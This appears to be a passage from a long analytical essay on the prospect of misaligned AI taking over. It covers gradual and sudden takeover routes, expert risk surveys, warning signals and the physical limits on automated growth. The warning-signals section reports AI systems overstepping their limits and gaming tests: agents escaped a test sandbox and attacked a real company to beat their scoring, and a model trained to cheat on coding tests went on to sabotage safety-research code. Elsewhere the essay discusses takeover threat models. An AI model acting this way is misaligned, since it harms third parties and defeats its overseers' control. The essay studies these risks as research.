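*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if no AI set out to take it. The paper gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well today. People guide these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people completely. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

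In the United States, payments to workers have made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People earn money by producing things for other people, then spend it on what they want. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, firms that kept employing people would lose business to firms that used AI. Managers would also let AI choose investments and suppliers, because waiting for a human to decide would put them at a disadvantage. Students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the change. As wages shrank, production would depend less on what ordinary people wanted to buy.

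The outcome depends on how completely AI replaces labour. Under the milder automation that Benzell and colleagues modelled, firms would continue to need workers.

Governments depend on people too. A state funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. It also needs loyal soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which can keep the army and the elite loyal while giving less attention to everyone else. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated policing would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but AI systems would draft the laws, interpret them and advise the politicians.

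Their argument about culture is similar. Until now, people have had to spread ideas themselves, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that wrote, recommended and responded to each other's material could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

One institution may not be able to correct another. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

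The "production web", a 2023 scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, shows how the economic part might work. One company after another automates its management, because automated firms make decisions faster and deal more easily with each other. Mines, factories and transport firms end up trading mostly among themselves. Growiec and Prettner quote Critch and Russell's description of "companies operating with no human involvement", whose activity no longer has to serve human values. If a regulator closed one of these firms, others could take over its contracts. A consumer boycott would achieve little, because consumers would no longer be the main customers.

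Every AI in this web might do exactly what its owner asked, so the gradual route is not a clear case of misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore apply the word "alignment" to whole institutions as well as to single systems. If AI systems came to make every important decision, in pursuit of ends that no human had chosen or would endorse, that would still be an AI takeover for the purposes of a projection.

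Critics can object that people would own the AI companies and could live well on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich for some time, but expect human influence over economic decisions to shrink anyway. There is also evidence that a group can keep political power without being economically necessary. Most pensioners do not work, yet politicians court their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

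These examples weaken the claim that governments look after only the people they need, but they don't refute it. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and Norway still relies on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers. History can't settle the question, because no country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Sudden route | Gradual route |
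|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to a few years | Probably years to decades |
| Visibility | Few public signs until late | Visible changes that may look like prosperity |
| Reversibility | Very difficult once the AI can defend itself | Each step reversible at first, but at a rising cost |
| Must an AI intend it? | Yes | No |

If developers could reliably give every AI the goals they intended, they would block the sudden route. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not be enough to stop the gradual one, because the pressure there comes from competition between firms and between states. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual route.

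A gradual shift of power to AI could be hard to stop even though people would see it happening. They would notice automated offices and AI-written laws, but each change might bring lower prices or better services, and no particular day would stand out as the time to resist. The shift would also be harder to date than a sudden seizure of power, and historians might disagree by decades about when it happened.

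Growiec and Prettner expect any takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones. Their argument is more convincing for the late stages of a takeover than for the early ones. A company that automates its purchasing department can hire buyers again the next year, but after a generation without human buyers, it might find nobody who knows how to do the job.

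The routes can also combine. A misaligned system would not have to capture power stations or weapons systems that people had already handed over to AI, so a world halfway along the gradual route would be more exposed to a sudden takeover than the present one.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge both routes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and that it will change society over decades, through institutions that people continue to control.

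"AI as Normal Technology" separates advances in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. A new model can appear in months, but hospitals, banks and courts take much longer to reorganise their work around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Similarly, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned buildings and working methods.

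Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can still have little effect on the world if people limit what it may do. Engineers already have many ways to control systems they do not fully trust, including audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, and they doubt that anyone would put an AI in charge of something important before it had proved reliable in less important tasks.

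Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the sudden route than to predictions of rapid economic change. In *AI 2027*, the decisive speed-up happens inside one company that is eager to use its own products, so it doesn't depend on hospitals or courts adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research also has bottlenecks, such as the time and computing power that experiments need. The progress multiplier is supposed to include those delays, but a multiplier of 10 is a guess about how much they will matter. The later part of the story, however, requires armies and governments to give AI authority quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption is good evidence against that.

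Requiring a track record would catch many faulty systems. It would be less useful against the kind of AI Bostrom describes, which would build up an excellent record because cooperating serves its goals.

The two sides also disagree about how competition affects human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that careless companies will be punished. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its permit to operate driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Growiec and Prettner think that cautious companies will lose out, because firms that wait for human decisions will fall behind firms that don't. Both effects are real, and which is stronger depends on whether losing control costs a company money. A crash is immediate, public and expensive, but a purchasing system that has slowly stopped serving human needs might be very profitable.

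Regulators could make companies keep people in charge even when this was unprofitable. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest if governments do so early, while they still depend on human voters, workers and soldiers. Slow adoption would give governments more time. But even if adoption took fifty years, it would be complete before 2080, and the rules would then have to withstand the same competitive pressure for more than two centuries to last until 2300.

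## How likely the event is, and what would signal it

No AI system has ever taken over a country, so nobody can estimate the chance of a takeover from past cases. Researchers have instead compared AI with other threats and inventions, surveyed specialists and run forecasting tournaments. Individual answers range from almost zero to 100 per cent, partly because people disagree and partly because they have been answering different questions.

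### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of comparable cases that forecasters use to estimate how likely an event is. To judge whether a kitchen renovation will finish late, for example, they can check how often other renovations did. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AI and used them to estimate its effects by 2070. He calls the work a rough exercise and expects readers to adjust the figures in light of other arguments.

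Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interprets and combines the classes. He also estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 per cent of humanity's resources. This is an expected share, so 20 per cent could mean a one-in-five chance that AI controls everything, or a certainty that AI controls a fifth and people control the rest. He thinks that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, lies between these two ranges.

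| Reference class | Quantity estimated | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species it drives extinct | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

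The figure for intelligent species is an average of very different cases, ranging from zero to 67 per cent depending on whether one looks at the large animals that died out soon after humans reached them, at birds on islands or at mammals in general. Asteroids produce a much lower figure, but an asteroid does not adapt when people try to survive it. For this reason, Freitas-Groff says that AI is probably more dangerous than accidental threats.

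The estimate for inventions shows how little evidence lies behind some of these numbers. No invention has yet killed everyone, but a forecaster should not conclude that none ever could. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical starting assumption, which in this case gives

chance of extinction per invention = 0.5 / (number of threatening inventions so far + 1)

The chance is 5.6 per cent if eight inventions have seemed threatening, and 0.6 per cent if eighty have. This estimate depends on the starting assumption and on what counts as threatening. The evidence is also a problem, because nobody would be here to count an invention that had killed everyone.

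Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts some of the criticism but rightly thinks the exercise shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. For example, anyone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 has to explain why AI is more like an asteroid than like a more intelligent species.

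### Surveys of researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, according to its *FAQ*. The 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, and the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

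A question in each of the last two rounds asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion may have been enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

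In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since about half of the respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and few people would ignore a danger of that size in another field.

AI Impacts also asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave this an even chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. These forecasts are about a capability, and a takeover could come later or never. They also depend heavily on wording. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. Answers about extinction may be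 just as sensitive to wording, since that question is hardly easier.

Nine in ten people did not reply, so those who did may also differ from their colleagues. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud or job losses.

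People who work on existential risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The question covered any cause, so these figures are not estimates of AI takeover alone. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a dictator who used obedient AI could also count.

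The attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One excluded any future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like today's remained. Another put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent and that of permanent disempowerment much higher. The attendees had largely chosen their work because they considered these risks serious, so their median estimate is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

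*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, where the selection effect was even stronger. The median answer before the event was about 50 per cent. The question resembled the one from AI Impacts but added that AI development would continue unimpeded.

The AI Impacts figure may now be influencing other estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, which matches the latest human median. The paper warns that these answers are not independent judgements and probably echo the models' training data, which includes published expert polls.

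### Forecasting tournaments and panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, tried to change each other's minds. The tournament aimed to improve on ordinary surveys, which rarely reward people for being right. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the trade magazine IDM, puts the tournament's estimate of AI-caused extinction this century near 3 per cent, but that was the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was well below 1 per cent.

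The participants also made short-run forecasts, and those about AI were too cautious. Both groups thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. This is a good reason to distrust the participants' sense of how fast AI improves. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can underestimate AI's mathematical ability and still be right that it will not kill everyone. People who gave a low risk because they expected slow progress should revise their estimates the most.

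In its 2026 work the institute separated these two issues. Between 19 May and 10 June it asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. The panel's members gave one set of answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

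| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow that large. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

Turning the table into a single forecast requires knowing how likely rapid progress is, which the panel has not quite estimated. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. This differs from giving the scenario a 23 per cent chance of coming true, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of colleagues to describe it as rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded its report to make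 this clear after a reader complained, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Why the numbers differ

| Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff, 2023 | Extinction caused by AI | 2070 | 0.01% to 17% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Experts about 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | None | Median 10% |
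| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of people | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

None of these questions is specifically about an AI takeover. If misaligned AI permanently took power without killing anyone, that would count for the summit attendees' question but not for the tournament's or the 2026 panel's. A war that people fought with AI weapons might count for the panel's question even if humans remained in charge afterwards.

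One person's estimates can vary with the outcome being estimated. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which is higher because it includes other causes, such as destructive new technologies or conflicts. Either figure could be reported as his "probability of doom". Christiano warned that both were rough guesses that changed from day to day.

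Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so whatever destroyed the world's institutions would need another way to kill all the survivors. A forecaster should therefore give extinction a lower probability than takeover, unless they expect extinction to happen mostly without a takeover.

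A low threshold for catastrophe produces high estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several rounds. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. The institute's panel, which considered catastrophes with at least 800 million deaths, gave a median estimate of 1 per cent or less for 2030.

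The deadline attached to a forecast can easily change when others repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" above 10 per cent. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) repeats this accurately in its main text but has "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger and then restates his deadline as 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030.

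Shendruk's larger complaint is that such numbers sound scientific although no data support them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, partly agrees. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he calls 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but says that nobody knows how to estimate it. Averaging 1,500 guesses does not produce a measurement. Still, refusing to give a number does not make the risk zero, and giving one clarifies whether "a real risk" means one in a thousand or one in two.

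The probability that AI causes human extinction this century is better given as a range than as a single figure, and estimates from below 1 per cent to about 10 per cent all have serious support. The probability of an AI takeover should be higher, but nobody has asked a large and varied group about it directly. The best substitute is the AI Impacts question, which combines takeover with extinction by other means and has no deadline.

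### What would count as a signal

An observation is useful as a warning only if it is more likely in a world heading for a takeover than in one that is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if a takeover is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose someone starts with a 5 per cent probability of an AI takeover. An observation that is twice as likely in a world heading for takeover than in one that is not raises the probability to about 9.5 per cent, and one that is ten times as likely raises it to about 34 per cent. An observation that is equally likely in both worlds leaves it at 5 per cent, however frightening it is.

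Some of the evidence comes from experiments on how AI systems acquire unintended goals. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave humans. As a control, the researchers trained the model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. This training did not produce the hostile answers. The model seems to have learned from the apparent purpose of the code as well as from the code itself.

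Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a method closer to ordinary training, letting a model practise on programming tasks where it could pass the automatic tests by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other situations, and sometimes tried to sabotage code written for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour went away.

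Both experiments support the claim that training can produce goals or habits that developers do not want, and that these can spread well beyond the original task. They are weaker evidence of takeover risk, because the researchers set up conditions in which they expected trouble, and hostile answers to a questionnaire do not show that a system would follow a hostile plan for months. The control and the change of instructions suggest that developers can sometimes prevent the problem once they understand it.

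Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents when they escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test awarded points, so that they could beat it.

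The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

These agents behaved much as Bostrom's argument about intermediate aims would predict. Nobody told them to break into a real company, but doing so was useful for getting a high score. The incident also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in restricted permissions, since one of the best-equipped AI companies failed to enforce them.

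On the other hand, the goal of beating a test lasts only as long as the test. Nothing in the investigators' account, as SMARTmania reports it, suggests that the agents wanted to keep running afterwards or to use what they had taken for a larger purpose. Incidents like this would probably also happen in a world where developers learn from such failures and keep control, especially early on. The incident should therefore raise estimates of how often agents will exceed their authority much more than estimates of how likely a takeover is.

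Some researchers have nevertheless become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not give a probability, so it is unclear how far he has moved from his earlier estimate of 22 per cent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. The sample is small, and "very plausible" could mean a wide range of probabilities.

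Evidence of lasting goals would be stronger if a system pursued the same unintended aim in unrelated tasks, hid it from testers and kept it after its developers tried to train it out. If the system also acquired money or computing power without its developers' knowledge, that would point more directly to a takeover. AI research that kept accelerating with little human help would be another sign of the sudden route. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that help them make further changes. He adds that this does not by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

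Anyone watching only for rebellious machines would miss a gradual loss of human control. David Krueger, who heads a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly hand decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war. A long fall in workers' share of national income might also give some warning, since it would suggest that the economy was coming to depend less on people, but it could mean only that shareholders were getting richer. A better test would be whether a bank, a ministry or an army could still do its work with its AI systems switched off for a month.

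Signals can also make the event less likely if they prompt governments to adopt effective rules. One such signal could be a single incident in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62 per cent chance of this by 2050. On the gradual route, such a response is less likely because there may never be an accident bad enough to make anyone act.

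### Whether "wild card" is still the right name

An event can be called unlikely even if many respondents give it a probability between 5 and 25 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below a third. Petersen's and Hiltunen's definitions of a wild card don't require a low probability anyway, so the median AI researcher's estimate of 10 per cent doesn't rule out calling misaligned AI a wild card.

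Misaligned AI fits less well into Markley's table. The typical AI researcher thinks extinction or severe disempowerment is improbable, while people outside the field argue about whether it is possible at all. Markley has no type for that combination.

A quarter of AI researchers give that outcome a probability of at least 25 per cent. They might also object that calling it a "wild card" makes one of humanity's main possible futures sound like a curiosity.

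It is still fair to call misaligned AI a "wild card", because most people who make long-range projections leave it out, but the label is a poor reason to keep doing so. According to IDM, many risk management systems treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action to reduce it. Most estimates of the chance of AI takeover cover longer periods, but so do long-range projections.

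## Industrial growth and the physical transformation of Earth and space

A company can double its stock of machines within a few years, but it also needs workers to run them. The world's population grows by less than 1 per cent a year, and each new worker takes about two decades to raise and train. AI that could do all human work, and build the robots and computers it ran on, would remove this limit on growth. If that AI were also misaligned and in power, its goals would determine what the new industry was for and when it stopped growing.

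### Growth without workers

Growiec and Prettner divide the inputs to production into hardware, which does physical work, and software, the information that directs the work. A crane is hardware. The crane operator's knowledge is software in this sense, and so is a program that does the operator's job. If AI can do everything that human minds do, and robots have replaced human muscles, output is

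Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

The function F combines hardware, αK, with software, its second term. K is the stock of machines and computers, N is the number of people, h is their average skill and A is the level of technology. ψχK is the thinking that computers do, which depends on how many there are and how good their programs are. Because hN and ψχK are added together, computers can substitute for people. Once K is very large, hN becomes negligible and output is roughly proportional to K. Doubling the machines then roughly doubles output, some of which can be more machines.

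If some of the thinking still needs people, adding computers can no longer make up for a fixed number of them, so output depends on how many people there are and how productive they become. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. A high elasticity means one input easily replaces the other. In the example below, machines and workers are equally important at first, and only the number of machines increases.

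| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the machines | Output with 10,000 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, the shortage of workers caps output. At 1, output keeps rising, but more slowly than the number of machines, until replacing worn-out machines takes all of the economy's investment. Lasting growth from machines alone requires an elasticity above 1. Growiec and Prettner note that it may have to be well above 1, but that machines do not have to be perfect substitutes for people.

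Growiec and Prettner expect growth in a fully automated economy to rise towards the pace at which computing power has accumulated in the past, 20 to 30 per cent a year. At that pace, output would double about every three years. They extrapolate this figure from decades in which people designed and built the chips. They also assume that energy will not run short, arguing that enough investment can get round some physical constraints.

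They argue that growth this fast requires an AI takeover, because managers, politicians and generals would otherwise hold up decisions that machines could make in seconds. They assume growth of 1.75 per cent a year if people stay in charge. This probably exaggerates the difference. A board of directors can approve a thousand identical factories in one afternoon, and slow approval of large plans would delay growth in an automated economy far less than slow approval of every purchase.

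*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reaches an even higher growth rate by a different method. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables record each industry's equipment and buildings. Binder replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy has to make like any other goods, and then calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything.

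In an economy with robot workers, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build factories. This calculation assumes no other new technology. Output would grow faster than it does today mostly because more of it would be reinvested. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff a large number of extra factories. With robots to staff them, extra factories would be worth building. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks.

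Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. He assumes that people own this economy and would receive the other half. A misaligned AI would have less reason to set aside so much for human consumption, so its economy could grow at closer to the maximum rate.

The early years would be slower because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. According to *The industrial explosion*, which also projects that automated industry would copy itself about once a year, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Binder estimates that US electricity generation would take about four years to double after the arrival of human-level AI and two more to double again. These figures come from a model of an economy that has never existed, but the data on what factories need are good, and a threefold error in the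 growth rate would change the dates by decades, not centuries.

### The case for bottlenecks

The economist William Nordhaus also treats substitution as the central question. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he asked whether the economy showed signs of approaching explosive growth and concluded that it did not. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post that summarises the published version, he devised six tests. One was whether productivity growth was speeding up, but he found that it was slowing down. Another was whether capital's share of income was heading for 100 per cent, as it should if machines were replacing labour entirely. He took the results to mean that explosive growth would not arrive before 2100.

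The tests can show that an explosion has not begun, but they are weaker evidence that one is far away. Even when machines do 90 per cent of the work, output still depends on people, so growth might look ordinary until quite late.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a large set of essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Unlimited output of some tasks therefore cannot make up for a shortage of others, just as a perfect engine cannot make up for a car's missing brakes. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". Within a single task, a machine can replace a worker completely. Automation therefore moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly, while the tasks that remain with people limit total output.

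Applied to US data since 1950, the model implies that machines' productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, automation and new ideas reinforce each other, but annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In an extreme case, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, but the model produces it because nothing limits growth once people no longer do any essential task. The paper is preliminary, and its record of which tasks firms automated in each year comes from queries to a ChatGPT research tool,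 a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had reached a similar theoretical conclusion in a 2019 paper. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, the paper showed that bottlenecks could restrain growth even under extensive automation, but that growth could still explode if AI took over the production of both goods and ideas. Economists therefore disagree less about the mathematics than the headlines about "20 per cent growth" and "2.5 per cent growth" suggest. Growth is modest under partial automation and very fast under complete automation, and economists disagree about whether, and how soon, the last essential tasks will be automated.

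Binder thinks that a few tasks that AI could not yet do would not limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. At 25 per cent a year, that would take about 13 years, during which AI systems would be working out how to automate the remaining tasks.

A shortage of computing power could also slow AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far extra thinking can replace extra computing power in that research. In one version of the model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so even a million brilliant AI researchers would make little progress without more computers. This is a serious objection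 to a sudden leap in software, but a weaker one to industrial growth over decades, because an automated economy could build more computers.

An AI takeover would also change which weak links limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. After a takeover, people would no longer have to make that decision. People may also always prefer human nurses, judges and singers, which limits the growth of an economy that exists to satisfy people but not of one that makes steel, chips and power stations for an AI. The best arguments for slow growth therefore assume that humans remain in charge, and they are much weaker if a misaligned AI takes over.

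### Energy and waste heat

An economy growing by 25 per cent a year until 2300 would multiply its output more than 10²⁶ times. Physical limits would stop that growth long before then, and heat is one of the firmest limits on Earth. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a lorry or a computer. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how this heat would affect a planet whose energy use kept growing.

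In 2022 the world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy, an average rate of about 20 terawatts. Earth receives sunlight at 1,360 watts per square metre facing the Sun, which averages 340 over the whole globe, and it reflects about 30 per cent. Multiplying the remainder by Earth's surface area gives about 120,000 terawatts of absorbed sunlight, 6,000 times as much as people use. The time that growth at rate *g* would take to close the gap is

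years = ln(120,000 / 20) / ln(1 + g)

If energy use grows by 2 per cent a year, close to the average since 1800, this gives about 440 years. At 25 per cent it gives about 39 years, and if energy use doubles every year, as in Binder's fastest case, it gives between 12 and 13 years.

Output can grow faster than energy use. An LED gives the same light as an old bulb for a fraction of the power, and a better program can do more with the same computer. If the energy needed for each unit of output fell by 2 per cent a year, an economy growing at 25 per cent a year would reach the limit on energy use in about 43 years instead of 39. If it fell by 10 per cent a year, this would take about 74 years. Output could keep rising after energy use stopped growing if the AI cared mainly about things like computation that it could keep making more efficient. But steel, cement and rockets each require a minimum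 amount of energy, so an economy that kept making more of them would run into the limit.

Serious damage would begin much earlier. A warm planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so in Balbi and Lingam's simple model the warming is

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/S)^¼ − 1]

Here 288 is Earth's average temperature in kelvin, Q is the heat from industry and S is the absorbed sunlight. Their thresholds for damage correspond to these levels of energy use, starting from today's:

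| Warming from waste heat | Likely effect | Energy use (terawatts) | Years at 25% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 10,400 | 28 | 315 |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 21,500 | 31 | 351 |
| 42°C | Earth begins to lose its water to space | 88,000 | 37 | 422 |

At 25 per cent, the first two rows are only about three years apart, and the first and third are nine or ten years apart. Growth that had harmed the climate only slightly for two decades could make much of the planet uninhabitable in the next decade.

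Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their model is crude. It leaves out other changes that would come with the heat, so it probably underestimates the warming. It gives 0.36°C of warming for the regional heat expected in the United States and western Europe in 2100, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in a full climate simulation. This hardly affects the dates, since at 25 per cent growth even a twofold error in the heat moves them by only about three years.

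Solar power delays the problem but doesn't remove it. A panel uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but it is darker than most of what it covers, so the planet reflects less sunlight. With perfect panels, the added heat would be 30 per cent of the power produced, so at 25 per cent annual growth each threshold would be reached about five years later. Real panels turn only part of the light into electricity, so they cover more ground for the same power and the delay is shorter. An AI could also cool the planet by shading it from space, though plants would get less light.

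### Climate, land and minerals

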